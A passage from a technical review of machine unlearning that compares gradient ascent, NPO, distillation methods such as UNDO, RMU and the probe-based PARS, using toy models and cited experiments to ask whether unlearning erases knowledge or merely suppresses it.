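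Larger and newer models can degrade similarly. Makovska and Fletcher (2026), in *Between Suppression and Collapse*, trained four models of roughly 12 to 14 billion parameters to stop endorsing two political narratives. They used two forms of GA, gradient difference and NPO, and saved checkpoints every 10 steps for up to 260 steps. Early checkpoints often still reproduced the narrative, while later ones could avoid it mainly by giving repetitive, broken or empty answers. The useful checkpoints usually came from the middle of a run, but the best step varied from 10 to 260 across models, languages, narratives and methods.

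### How soon NPO slows down

NPO uses the same gradient as GA but multiplies each answer's contribution by a weight:

$$w = \frac{2r^\beta}{1 + r^\beta}, \qquad r = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

At the start $r = 1$ and $w = 1$, so NPO begins as GA. Fan and colleagues found that most values of $w$ stayed close to 1 throughout the first pass through the forget set, and they warn that this early phase can already make the model much less useful.

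$\beta$ determines how quickly the weight $w$ falls as $r$ falls. In the two-number model, the retrained model's probability corresponds to $r = e^{-4}$, where $w$ is 0.036 for $\beta = 1$ and 0.80 for $\beta = 0.1$. The table shows the resulting push on the log-odds, $w(1-p)$.

| Probability of the answer | GA | NPO, $\beta = 1$ | NPO, $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.982 (original model) | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
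| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.337 | 0.483 |
| 0.018 (retrained model) | 0.982 | 0.035 | 0.788 |
| 0.0003 | 1.000 | 0.0007 | 0.621 |

With $\beta = 0.1$, the weight falls to 0.036 only when $r = e^{-40}$. Because $r$ compares the probabilities of whole answers, a long answer can reach this value with only a small drop per token. A 20-token answer reaches it if each token's log-probability falls by 2, while a one-token answer needs its token's log-probability to fall by 40.

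NPO's updates never stop completely. Zhang and colleagues proved that, for logistic regression with nearly independent forget examples, the weights move away from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps under GA, but only to its logarithm under NPO. This slower drift protects the rest of the model, but it does not favour erasure, because $w$ depends only on the output ratio $r$.

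### Running the two-number model

In this example, plain gradient descent starts at $k = 8$ and $s = 0$, takes very small steps, and stops when the answer's probability reaches the retrained model's 0.018. The log-odds are $k - s - 4$, so each step lowers $k$ and raises $s$ by the same amount. Training stops at $(4, 4)$, the mixed model from the earlier table, where half of the stored strength is gone.

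GA and NPO follow exactly the same path here. Their weights change how fast the model moves along it, not its direction.

Now suppose the forget set contains 100 such facts, each with its own $k$, and one suppressor acts on all of them. Every fact pushes $s$ up, but only one fact pushes each $k$ down, so $s$ moves 100 times as fast as any $k$. If each $k$ has fallen by $a$, then $s = 100a$, and the stopping condition gives

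$$(8 - a) - 100a - 4 = -4, \qquad a = \tfrac{8}{101} \approx 0.08$$

Training ends near $k = 7.92$ and $s = 7.92$. Resetting the one suppressor restores all 100 answers to a probability of 0.981. The suppressor caused most of the drop in the answers' probability because all the facts shared it.

Running GA for longer is a poor remedy. With one fact, $k$ reaches zero when $s = 8$, by which time the log-odds are −12 instead of −4. With 100 facts, $k$ reaches zero only when $s = 800$.

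The result of this illustration depends on assuming that all the facts are equally strong, that a suppressor affecting them equally is available from the start, and that no retain loss opposes it. The optimizer matters most. Developers usually train language models with Adam or its variant AdamW, which rescale each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients. Zhang and colleagues used AdamW and remark that it is insensitive to the scale of the loss. If every step used all 100 facts, Adam would move $s$ and each $k$ at the same rate, and training would end at $(4, 4)$ again. With small batches, the suppressor would regain part of its advantage, because it gets a gradient at every step, while each $k$ gets one only when its fact is in the batch.

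Networks multiply signals as well as subtract them, so unlearning even a single fact can change one factor much more than another. Suppose a neuron fires with strength $a$ when the prompt names the author, an output weight $u$ passes this on to the answer, and the log-odds are $ua - 4$. Both numbers are adjustable, starting at $a = 8$ and $u = 1$. The gradient for $u$ is proportional to $a$, and the gradient for $a$ is proportional to $u$, so $u$ falls eight times as fast at first. Gradient descent with small steps keeps $a^2 - u^2$ constant at 63. When $u$ reaches zero, the answer has the retrained model's probability, but $a$ is still $\sqrt{63}$, or about 7.94. Adam would leave it at about 7.

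If GA continues, $u$ becomes negative and the gradient for $a$ changes sign. Training then strengthens the neuron that recognizes the author, because that neuron now makes the answer less likely. *Hidden not Deleted* notes that researchers have identified suppressive neurons in unlearned language models. However, the outcome depends on the starting sizes of $a$ and $u$. If both begin at $\sqrt{8}$, they shrink together toward zero and the fact disappears.

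### Which layers move in trained networks

Under plain gradient descent, each group of weights contributes to the first small change in the loss in proportion to its share of the squared gradient. Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, measured these shares in ResNet-18, an image classifier. When the forget set was one class of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, about 92 percent of the squared gradient lay in the output layer and the last two of the network's four blocks. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 finer classes, the figure was 81 percent. The gradient on the retained classes was distributed in nearly the same way, so the concentration came from the trained network and not from the class to be forgotten.

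Habbati and colleagues then trained the classifier to give images from the forget class random wrong labels, and it stopped predicting that class altogether. To test what was left, they averaged the representations of five images from the class and checked whether other images of it lay closest to that average. On CIFAR-10, about 94 percent did, compared with 41.5 percent in a retrained model.

A second experiment counts against the explanation that the class survived because the updates landed late in the network. Habbati and colleagues froze the last block and the output layer, so that only earlier weights could change. Accuracy on the forget class still fell to between 0 and 4 percent, but a linear probe identified 96.8 percent of its CIFAR-10 images, compared with 98.0 percent after an update that included the late layers and 91.8 percent in the retrained model. On CIFAR-100, moving the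 update closer to the stored content left more of it intact on the five-image test, which recovered 59.0 percent with the late layers frozen and 25.5 percent without freezing. The second figure matches the retrained model.

The gradient may not be concentrated in the same way in language models. Wang and colleagues measured, layer by layer, the product of the gradients of the forget loss and the prediction loss. For GA on the forget set, these gradients are exact opposites, so their product is minus the squared gradient, the quantity Habbati and colleagues measured. In Llama-2-7B on TOFU, it was much larger in magnitude in the first 11 layers than in the middle or later ones. It was also large in the output layer, where it did not settle toward zero during training. Wang and colleagues suggest that this layer keeps rescaling its outputs because the GA loss has no lower limit. Their measurement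 shows where GA's gradient is largest, but given the frozen classifier result, a large gradient in the early layers should not be taken as evidence of erasure.

### Output training that weakens stored content

*Hidden not Deleted* gives evidence that training on outputs can sometimes remove much of what a network stores. Its networks are small enough to trace every contribution. In each, an encoder compresses 16 attributes, each present with probability 0.1, into four hidden numbers, from which the network reconstructs all 16. In the main experiments, two attributes, A and B, point in opposite directions in the hidden representation. The suppression loss is the reconstruction error plus a penalty on B's output. Like a likelihood loss, it depends only on outputs.

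The detection score for B is the probability that an input with B ranks above one without it, so 0.5 is chance. With the encoder frozen, the score from B's output fell to 0.504, and restoring one bias raised it to 0.820. Freezing the encoder guarantees that the representation of B survives, so this result is little evidence of whether training would suppress or erase B if it could do either. When the encoder could learn as fast as the decoder, the size of B's encoder weights fell from 0.2 to 0.0023. Restoring the bias then gave a score of 0.501, and a linear probe of the hidden activations reached only 0.511.

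To find the cause, the experimenters took 30 networks suppressed with a frozen encoder, unfroze the encoder, and continued training on different parts of the loss.

| Further training | Size of B's encoder weights | Linear probe | Tree-based probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2000 | 0.867 | 0.931 |
| The 15 other outputs, B present in some inputs | 0.0025 | 0.508 | 0.718 |
| The 15 other outputs, B absent from all inputs | 0.2000 | 0.702 | 0.927 |
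| B's output only | 0.1756 | 0.882 | 0.944 |

Training only the other outputs, with no loss on B's own, almost eliminated B's contribution. Training only B's output hardly weakened that contribution, probably because an output already clipped to zero passes back little or no gradient.

The explanation is interference. B shares four hidden numbers with 15 other attributes and helps predict none of them, so its contribution only adds error to their reconstructions. A theorem in the paper makes this exact for a simplified case in which B is independent of the other attributes and the rest of the network stays fixed. If $v$ is B's contribution to the hidden representation, the loss on the other $n - 1$ outputs is

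$$L(v) = L(0) + \frac{\sigma_B^2}{n}\, v^\top H v$$

where $n = 16$, $\sigma_B^2$ is the variance of B, and $H$ measures how strongly the other outputs respond to each hidden direction. Gradient descent shrinks $v$ in every direction that affects those outputs and leaves it unchanged in directions that don't.

Even so, some of B remained. The tree-based probe, which can detect nonlinear patterns, still scored 0.718 where the linear probe was close to guessing. Adding noise of 10 percent of the original hidden signal reduced that score to 0.506, so what remained was faint. Because the comparison is with the network before suppression, not with one trained without B, it shows that B was weakened but not that it was erased.

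The same pressure could make a retain loss erase some of the forgotten content in a language model, but only if that content is active while the model trains on retained text. TOFU's retain questions are about other authors, so they are unlikely to activate much of what the model stores about Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. This resembles the experiment in which B was absent from every input and its encoder weights did not change.

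## Experiments that match outputs and compare what is left

Researchers can test directly whether suppression and erasure can produce similar outputs. They bring a model's outputs close to those of a retrained model, then measure what information remains in the model. One of the first such experiments changed only a network's last layer.

### Changing only the last layer

Jeon, Jeung and colleagues (2024), in *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric for Strong Unlearning*, asked whether the usual output-based tests would detect a model that had forgotten nothing internally. They trained ResNet-18 on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, then tried to remove one class. The network has an encoder, which turns an image into features, and a head, a single linear layer that turns those features into class scores. Their method, head distillation, keeps the encoder fixed and trains only the head.

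The head learns to copy the original model's outputs with the forgotten class masked. Masking sets the logit of that class, $c$, to minus infinity, which gives the target probabilities

$$q_i(x) = \frac{P_o(i \mid x)}{1 - P_o(c \mid x)} \quad \text{for } i \ne c, \qquad q_c(x) = 0$$

where $P_o$ is the original model. Suppose the original gives a photograph probabilities of 0.90 for "cat", 0.08 for "dog" and 0.02 for "deer". If "cat" is the class to forget, the targets are 0, 0.8 and 0.2. Training minimizes the KL divergence between these targets and the new head's outputs over the whole training set. The masked outputs stand in for those of the retrained model, which the method never consults.

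The head's outputs can be brought arbitrarily close to these targets by lowering only the bias of the forgotten class, which corresponds to $s$ in the two-number model. Since the encoder doesn't change, it computes the same features for every image as before.

Jeon and colleagues compared head distillation with five published methods. All six made the network misclassify every training image of the forgotten class. The team then used two output-based tests to measure how close each method came to the retrained model. The first was a membership inference attack, in which a small classifier is trained to distinguish training images from unseen ones by how uncertain the model's outputs are. The score is the share of forget images it classifies as training images. The second was the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two output distributions differ.

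Head distillation came closest to the retrained model on the membership test and second closest on the divergence. It took 6.2 seconds, 30 to 60 times faster than the other methods, while retraining took about two and a half hours. Its outputs were only close to the retrained model's, so a finer comparison might have distinguished them, but the tests then in common use did not.

### What a new head can recover

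To find out what the encoders still held, Jeon and colleagues gave each network a new head with random weights. They froze the encoder and trained the head on 2 percent of the training data, about 1,000 images. An encoder passes this test of erasure if its new head recognizes the forgotten class no better than the head trained on the retrained model's encoder.

On the retrained encoder, the new head recognized at most 41 percent of the test images from the forgotten class. This is well above zero because features learned from the other nine classes also help with the tenth, and the small training sample included some labelled examples of it. On the encoders from three published methods, the new head recognized over 82 percent. The first method, random labelling, is the wrong-label training that Habbati and colleagues also used. The second, SalUn, does the same but changes only the weights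 it ranks as most relevant. The third, Bad-T, trains the network to imitate a deliberately bad teacher on the forget images.

A head-distilled network, like the frozen encoders in *Hidden not Deleted*, would do exactly as well as the original on this test by design. The three published methods are more informative evidence because Jeon and colleagues did not freeze their encoders.

### The Information Difference Index

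Jeon and colleagues also wanted a number for how much remained across several layers. Let $Y$ be 1 if an image belongs to the forgotten class and 0 otherwise, and let $Z_\ell$ be the features at layer $\ell$. They estimated the mutual information $I(Z_\ell; Y)$ by freezing the network up to layer $\ell$, resetting the later layers to random values, and training those layers to tell the two kinds of image apart. The Information Difference Index (IDI) compares the estimates for the unlearned model (u), the original (o) and the retrained model (r):

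$$\mathrm{IDI} = \frac{\sum_\ell \big(I(Z_\ell^{(u)};Y) - I(Z_\ell^{(r)};Y)\big)}{\sum_\ell \big(I(Z_\ell^{(o)};Y) - I(Z_\ell^{(r)};Y)\big)}$$

If the estimates sum to 0.60 for the original, 0.30 for the retrained model and 0.40 for the unlearned one, the index is one third. A score of 0 matches the retrained model and a score of 1 matches the original. Head distillation scores 1 by construction. A negative score means the unlearned model's features are even less informative about the class than the retrained model's. For ResNet-18, the sum covers only the last two blocks, because the original and retrained models hardly differ in the earlier ones.

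| Model (CIFAR-10, ResNet-18) | Test accuracy (%) | Membership score (%) | IDI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 95.64 | 10.64 | 0 |
| SCRUB | 95.37 | 19.73 | −0.056 |
| GA with a retain term | 93.10 | 25.37 | 0.334 |
| Further training on retained images | 95.12 | 0.17 | 0.671 |
| Random labelling | 95.66 | 0.00 | 0.830 |
| SalUn | 95.42 | 0.01 | 0.936 |

GA's score of 0.334 means that about two thirds of the gap between the original and the retrained model had disappeared. Jeon and colleagues ran a version of GA called NegGrad+, which also trains on the retained images, so the score is for a method similar to gradient difference, not for plain GA. The same method scored 0.392 on CIFAR-100 and 0.328 when forgetting five classes of ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Some of the reduction in the gap may come from general damage to the network, since test accuracy on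 CIFAR-10 fell by 2.5 percentage points. Jeon and colleagues warn that a low score can reflect a loss of information about all classes, including those the network should keep.

All five unlearning methods in the table started from the original weights and used losses that depend only on the network's outputs, yet their scores range from −0.056 to 0.936. SCRUB, which trains the network to imitate the original on retained images and to depart from it on forget images, scored slightly below the retrained model. This counts against any claim that output-based training can only suppress. SCRUB was less successful on other tasks, with scores of 0.339 on CIFAR-100 and 0.517 on the five ImageNet classes.

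The index depends on what a trained network can extract, so it differs from the true mutual information. If no two images from different classes produce exactly the same features, the features determine the class completely, and the true mutual information is at its maximum for every model, including the retrained one. The estimates differ because the class is easier to read from some models' features than from others. Ease of reading is arguably more useful for studying recovery, but a low index doesn't prove that the information is absent.

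A method that scores well on a small task can also score badly on a larger one. Jeon and colleagues' own method, COLA, first pulls the features of each retained class into a tight cluster and then trains the whole network on the retained images. It scored 0.010 on CIFAR-10 and 0.040 on the five ImageNet classes. *Erase at the Core* (Lee, Kim and Kim, 2026) tested COLA on 100 ImageNet classes. Its accuracy on the forgotten classes was zero, but the index was 0.867. The paper reports only the size of the index, not its sign, but over-removal is an unlikely explanation because the features remained very similar to the original model's.

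That similarity is weak evidence by itself. On a scale where 100 means identical to the original, COLA's features scored 89.3 and the retrained model's scored 86.2. The retrained model never saw the 100 classes, yet it developed much the same features for them as the original did. A method that drives this similarity far below 86 therefore makes the model less like the retrained one.

### Two students of one teacher

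Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, removed two weaknesses of the head distillation experiment. They let every weight change and trained to match the outputs of a model that had never seen the forget data.

Lee and colleagues ran the experiment in two settings. In the language setting, they trained a 100-million-parameter model on a billion tokens of English web text and a billion tokens of Korean, with Korean as the ability to remove. A second model of the same design trained on the English text alone. In the arithmetic setting, the models had 300 million parameters and trained for 1,000 steps on English text mixed with arithmetic, written as equations or word problems. One model trained on all four operations, while the other trained on only addition and subtraction, with extra English text in place of multiplication and division. Lee and colleagues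 call the model without the forget data the oracle. The English-only model is a retrained model in the sense used here, while the arithmetic oracle is a close stand-in, because its training replaced the forget data instead of leaving it out.

They then trained two students to copy the oracle's outputs. One started from the original model, which had the ability to be forgotten, and the other from random weights. Both minimized

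$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{C}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{n} P_T(i \mid C)\,\log\frac{P_T(i \mid C)}{P_\theta(i \mid C)}\right]$$

where $P_T$ is the oracle, acting as teacher, and the average runs over contexts $C$ from the full training data, Korean or multiplication included. Unlike GA and NPO, this loss compares the entire distribution over next tokens, and it tells the student how a model without the ability would respond. For both students, the loss fell close to zero.

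Lee and colleagues tested for erasure by training the oracle and both students on the forget data for 500 steps, or about 8 million tokens of Korean in the language setting. They tried ten learning rates and recorded the best result among them at each point in training. The student that started from the original weights regained the ability much faster than the student that started from random weights, which relearned about as slowly as the oracle. The order was the same at every learning rate.

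Both students had the same teacher, loss and text, so the difference must come from where they started. In the two-number model, suppose the teacher gives the answer a probability of 0.018. To match it, a student that starts from the original model at $(8, 0)$ moves to $(4, 4)$, while one that starts near zero, at $(0.2, 0.1)$, moves to $(0.15, 0.15)$. Resetting $s$ to 0 then raises the answer's probability to 0.50 in the first student but only to 0.021 in the second. The first student also relearns almost twice as fast, because training can both raise $k$ and lower $s$, while the second has almost no suppressor to lower.

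The randomly initialized student also processed a billion tokens of Korean while being trained to match the oracle's outputs. This did not help it learn Korean quickly later, presumably because the content of the targets mattered more than exposure to the text, and the targets came from a model that could not predict Korean.

The gap between the students could also exist because the one built on the original model had about twice as much training in total, and a better-trained network might learn any new skill faster. But the other student had trained on about twice as many tokens as the English-only oracle and relearned at a similar speed, which suggests that the amount of training was not the main cause. Training all three models on a language that none of them had seen would test this.

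The match between outputs was also imperfect. The loss is an average over sampled text, so it can be near zero even if the outputs differ greatly in rare contexts. If one context in 100,000 had a KL divergence of 5, it would add only 0.00005 to the average. The pretrained student might therefore still produce some Korean on prompts unlike anything in the sample. The experiment shows that fast relearning is possible when outputs agree closely on a broad range of text, but it doesn't test what would happen if they agreed on every possible prompt.

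*Bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning*, a later essay by one of the co-authors, concludes more broadly that it may be impossible to remove an ability from a finished model with little compute and in a way that survives further training. It argues that networks don't store abilities in separate parts, so removing one means rebuilding structure that also supports others. This is a conjecture, because experiments in two small-scale settings can only show that output matching fails in those settings, and SCRUB's result on CIFAR-10 shows that the outcome of output-based training varies. However, SCRUB's network was tested with a new head, not with 500 steps of relearning, so it might still have relearned quickly.

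### Distilling into fresh weights

If the starting point makes the difference, a developer could unlearn first and then train a new network to copy the result. Lee and colleagues do this without an oracle, in a method they call Unlearn-and-Distill. They apply an ordinary unlearning method to the original model, then train a randomly initialized student to copy the unlearned model's outputs on the original training text.

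Training a new student to match a model's outputs should leave suppressed abilities behind, for the same reason that output-based losses are unreliable. A suppressed ability has little or no effect on the outputs, so a loss computed from them gives the student almost no training signal for acquiring it.

Lee and colleagues produced teachers with three methods: gradient difference, MaxEnt and RMU. MaxEnt pushes the outputs on forget text toward a uniform distribution, and RMU pushes hidden representations of forget text in a random direction. In both settings and with all three methods, the distilled student resisted relearning better than its teacher, and in some cases it came close to the model trained without the forget data.

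The weakest result was for RMU in arithmetic. The RMU teacher still solved 6.8 percent of the multiplication and division problems, compared with 1.3 percent for MaxEnt, and it had also lost more of its addition and subtraction ability. Lee and colleagues suggest that a student's resistance depends on how well the teacher forgot and retained. The two-number model shows how a teacher with incomplete blocking could pass knowledge to its student. A teacher at $k = 8$ and $s = 6$ gives the answer a probability of 0.119. A student that starts at $(0, 0)$ can match this only by raising $k$ to 2, so it stores part of the fact.

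A student can resist relearning like the retrained model and still produce different outputs, because it copies the outputs of its unlearned teacher. Before unlearning, the language model's average loss on Korean text was 3.47 per token. Gradient difference raised it to as much as 35.1, and MaxEnt raised it to 12.4. A uniform guess over the model's vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens would give a loss of about 12.5. The MaxEnt teacher's loss was therefore almost exactly that of a uniform guess, while the gradient difference teacher assigned the correct Korean token a far lower probability than chance.

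### Noise in place of a fresh start

Training a new network from random weights costs about as much as retraining. Lee and colleagues therefore developed a cheaper version, Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs (UNDO), in which the student starts as a damaged copy of the unlearned model:

$$\theta_{\text{perturbed}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N$$

Here $\theta_{\text{suppressed}}$ contains the unlearned model's weights, and $N$ is random noise of the kind used to initialize a new network. $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old model to discard, and $\beta$ scales the noise. The student starts from fresh random weights when $\alpha = \beta = 1$, and as a copy of its teacher when $\alpha = 0$. Most of the experiments used $\beta = 0.1$, so the damage came mainly from shrinking the weights. For example, with $\alpha = 0.6$, a weight of 0.50 that draws a noise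 value of 0.30 becomes $0.4 \times 0.50 + 0.6 \times 0.1 \times 0.30 = 0.218$.

In the two-number model, suppose unlearning has left the forgotten fact at $(4, 4)$, while a retained fact has $k = 8$ and no suppressor. Shrinking every value by 60 percent moves the forgotten fact to $(1.6, 1.6)$. Its probability is still 0.018, but resetting the suppressor now raises it only to 0.083, compared with 0.50 before. The retained fact falls to $k = 3.2$ and a probability of 0.31. Distillation then restores the retained fact, because the student's output differs from the teacher's there, and leaves the forgotten fact unchanged, because the outputs already agree. In a real network, the layers multiply one another's signals, so shrinking also disturbs the forgotten outputs, and the method separates forgotten from retained facts less cleanly.

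Lee and colleagues trained each damaged model by distillation until it recovered at least 95 percent of its teacher's performance on the retained task or had gone through the training data once. They then scored its resistance to relearning from 0 (the unlearned model) to 1 (the model trained on filtered data). More damage gave more resistance but required more repair. In the language setting, the tradeoff was roughly linear, and even $\alpha = 0.2$ helped noticeably. In arithmetic, $\alpha$ had to reach about 0.55 before the improvement was substantial. $\beta$ mattered much less than $\alpha$.

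At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data with 60 to 80 percent of the compute, measured in training steps. But each distillation step also runs the teacher on the text, which adds about a third to the computation if teacher and student are the same size. With equal batches, UNDO therefore uses roughly 80 to 107 percent as much computation as retraining, unless the developer has stored the teacher's outputs in advance.

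UNDO more clearly reduces the labelling required. To filter a training set, a developer must decide for every document whether it contains forget material. UNDO needs such labels only for the unlearning step, which used about 0.01 percent of the pretraining data. The distillation text can remain unlabelled, though it must be broad enough to restore everything the model should keep.

According to the essay, sufficient damage is necessary for lasting removal but does not guarantee it. The essay also connects the role of fresh weights to research on "subliminal learning", in which a student picks up a teacher's traits from seemingly unrelated data, but only if both started from the same weights. If that account applies here, partial noise carries a risk that fresh weights avoid, because a lightly damaged student still shares much of its teacher's weights.

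### A larger model and too little text

Korean and multiplication are broad abilities that made up a large part of the training data, so the results may not apply to a single fact about one author. The models were also far smaller than commercial systems. Lee and colleagues therefore tried UNDO on Gemma-2-2B, a publicly available Google model with about 2 billion parameters. They used the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, which has multiple-choice questions on knowledge relevant to biological weapons and cyberattacks.

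UNDO slowed relearning of both subjects, whether the unlearning step used MaxEnt or RMU. But it lowered the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by an average of 4.88 percentage points, and some competing methods offered a similar balance between resistance to relearning and general ability. UNDO's advantage was much weaker than in the smaller settings, where it had clearly beaten the alternatives.

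The amount of damage the model could survive was the main constraint. Lee and colleagues used $\alpha = 0.25$ because stronger damage was beyond repair with the text they had:

| $\alpha$ | MMLU accuracy after distillation |
|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 0.55 |
| 0.25 | 0.49 |
| 0.35 | 0.37 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 |

Each MMLU question has four options, so random guessing scores about 0.25. Google trained Gemma-2-2B on 2 trillion tokens, and the distillation used 300 million, or 0.015 percent as many. At $\alpha = 0.6$, the small models needed about 35 percent of their original training data in the language setting and 20 percent in arithmetic. Lee and colleagues expect that companies with the full training data and more compute could repair heavier damage. They didn't test this, and the required share may change with scale. If it stayed at 35 percent, repairing Gemma-2-2B would take 700 billion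 tokens.

Relearning speed is also an indirect measure of what a model still stores, because knowledge can return quickly for other reasons.

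## Adding a signal from inside the model

An objective can favour erasure over suppression only if it includes a quantity that differs between the two. In the two-number model, the stored strength $k$ differs. Adding $0.01k^2$ to the NPO loss leaves the erased model's loss at 0.036 but raises the suppressed model's loss ($k = 8$, $s = 8$) to 0.676.

No single weight in a real network corresponds to $k$, so an objective has to estimate $k$ from something measurable inside the model. Researchers have tried using hidden representations, probe predictions, and the contributions of individual neurons.

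### A random target for hidden states

RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning, comes from *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), the paper behind the test of weapons-related knowledge. RMU moves the hidden states of one layer toward a random vector whenever the model processes forget text. In its usual form, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RMU}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_f}\Big[\sum_t \lVert h_\theta(t) - c\,u \rVert^2\Big] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x \in D_r}\Big[\sum_t \lVert h_\theta(t) - h_0(t) \rVert^2\Big]$$

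Here $h_\theta(t)$ is the layer's hidden state at token $t$, $h_0(t)$ is the same state in the original model, $u$ is a random vector of length 1, and $c$ sets the length of the target. The second term keeps the states on retained text close to their original values.

Because this loss depends on hidden states, it can give different scores to two models with the same outputs. But changing a representation doesn't necessarily remove the information in it. If the forget term reached zero, every forget token would produce the same vector at that layer, and no probe there could distinguish one author from another. In practice training stops earlier, and the squared distance doesn't measure how much information about the author remains in the differences between vectors.

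Suppose the original hidden state is $(3, 5)$ for "born in Kuwait City" and $(3, -5)$ for "born elsewhere", and the target is $(20, 0)$. Both states start at a squared distance of 314 from the target. If training moves them to $(20, 0.1)$ and $(20, -0.1)$, the squared distance falls to 0.01. The later layers may no longer respond to such a small difference, so the model stops giving the answer, but a probe can still tell the two states apart by the sign of the second number.

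Some variants of RMU preserve information even when the hidden states match their targets exactly. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes two. Adaptive RMU makes the target's length proportional to the length of the original hidden state, so a probe can still read the original length. The other, random steering vector, sets the target to the original hidden state plus a random vector. If that vector is the same for every token, a probe can subtract it and recover the original state completely.

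RMU also changes weights in only a small window of layers. Later layers that store part of a fact keep their weights but receive an input they can no longer use. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) objects that the random push does not depend on which features carry the target knowledge, and argues for a more selective one.

### What generative probes recover

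Li, Pan and colleagues reported that linear probes could not recover the knowledge their method had removed. Those probes had to pick the right option in a multiple-choice question. Reisizadeh and colleagues instead had their probes write the answer.

They attached a copy of the unlearned model's output layer to a hidden layer $\ell$ and trained only this copy, $W^{(\ell)}$, on 80 percent of the forget questions:

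$$\min_{W^{(\ell)}} \; \mathbb{E}_{(q,a)}\Big[-\sum_t \log P_{W^{(\ell)}}\big(a_t \mid R^{(\ell)}(q, a_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

Here $q$ is the question, $a$ the answer, and $R^{(\ell)}$ the hidden representation at layer $\ell$. The probe then answered the other 20 percent of the questions. An output layer is also linear up to the softmax, so the probe's advantage probably comes more from its task than from greater complexity. A model can rank four options badly while its hidden states still contain enough information to write the answer.

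On the biology part of WMDP, RMU looked best by the usual test, multiple-choice accuracy. It scored 31.2 percent, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing, compared with 42.5 for NPO and 41.6 for SimNPO. With generative probes, the order reversed, and the RMU model leaked substantially more than the others. The output-based methods leaked too. One question, about a news article, was what year Paul O'Grady had hosted a stag party. The NPO model answered 2004 and the SimNPO model 2000, but probes at layer 28 of both models produced the correct answer, 2005.

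The experiment has no retrained model for comparison, and a retrained model also answers some of the news questions correctly, so it is hard to say how much of this content should have been gone. The probe also trains on answers about the same authors or articles that appear in its test, so it may learn some of the content itself. The results show that outputs can understate what an unlearned model's hidden states contain, but they don't show how far each model is from erasure.

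### Training against a probe

The same paper turns the probe into a training signal. Probe-Adversarial Representation Suppression (PARS) attaches probes to a set $\Lambda$ of hidden layers. A probe with weights $\phi^{(\ell)}$ has the following loss on forget text:

$$\mathcal{L}_p^{(\ell)}(\theta, \phi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_f}\Big[-\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_t \log P_{\phi^{(\ell)}}\big(x_t \mid R_\theta^{(\ell)}(x_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

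The full objective subtracts the loss of the best available probes:

$$\min_\theta \Big[\mathcal{L}_f(\theta) + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_r(\theta) - \frac{\beta}{|\Lambda|}\min_\phi \sum_{\ell \in \Lambda}\mathcal{L}_p^{(\ell)}(\theta, \phi)\Big]$$

The forget term $\mathcal{L}_f$ is the NPO loss, and $\mathcal{L}_r$ is the ordinary training loss on the retain set. Training updates the probes to lower their prediction loss and updates the model's hidden states to raise it. A model that blocks the answer only in its last layers now has a higher total loss than one whose hidden states don't contain the answer, because a probe at an earlier layer can still predict it.

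Reisizadeh and colleagues compared PARS with other methods before and after 75 steps of relearning on a small part of the forget set. One of those methods, SAM, adds sharpness-aware training to NPO to make the loss less sensitive to small changes in the weights. In the table, lower scores mean less recall of the forget content, and the arrows show the change during relearning.

| Method | TOFU answers | News, verbatim text | News, questions |
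|---|---|---|---|
| Original, before unlearning | 26.7 | 56.3 | 63.7 |
| NPO | 18.6 → 20.4 | 0.3 → 41.5 | 41.3 → 50.1 |
| SAM | not tested | 0.0 → 41.3 | 42.3 → 50.1 |
| RMU | 17.4 → 26.4 | not tested | not tested |
| PARS | 13.0 → 20.4 | 0.9 → 26.8 | 40.1 → 45.3 |

PARS made the clearest difference to verbatim recall of news articles, where its score after relearning was 35 percent lower than SAM's. (The paper's text gives 61 percent, which doesn't match its table.) On the news questions, the score was about 10 percent lower. On TOFU, PARS scored well below NPO before relearning but level with it afterward, so the probe term gave no lasting advantage.

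Even before relearning, PARS scored 40.1 on the news questions, above the 33.3 that Fan and colleagues reported for the retrained model. On TOFU, PARS may have made the forget text too improbable. A standard membership score, based on how probable the forget text is compared with other possible tokens, was −1.8 for the original model, −3.6 for NPO and −104.6 for PARS. Reisizadeh and colleagues count lower scores as better, but a model that was never trained on the text would hardly score that low. The PARS score looks more like the excessive blocking that Kaleem detected from log-probabilities.

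The extra term added about two hours of training on each benchmark. It also required 50 percent more memory on TOFU and 15 percent more on the news articles.

### What a probe penalty cannot detect

A probe penalty penalizes only information that its family of probes can recover. PARS uses the hidden states only to find the lowest loss that any probe in the family can reach. Two models with the same lowest loss therefore get the same penalty, even if a different kind of probe could recover the answer from one of them.

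For example, suppose a hidden state has two coordinates, $a$ and $b$, each equally likely to be $+1$ or $-1$. Equal signs mean "born in Kuwait City" and opposite signs mean "born elsewhere". Neither coordinate reveals anything by itself. The best linear probe gives both answers a probability of one half for every state, exactly as it would if the coordinates were noise. Yet two ordinary neurons can extract the answer, because

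$$\max(0, a + b) + \max(0, -a - b)$$

equals 2 when the signs agree and 0 when they differ. *Hidden not Deleted* found a milder case in a trained network, where a tree-based probe could still detect an attribute that a linear probe had almost lost.

More powerful probes would narrow this gap, but they could also learn the forget text themselves, so their success would be weaker evidence about the model. The choice of layers also matters. In the stag-party example, the probe at layer 28 of the PARS model produced nonsense, but layer 28 was one of the four layers that PARS had trained on.

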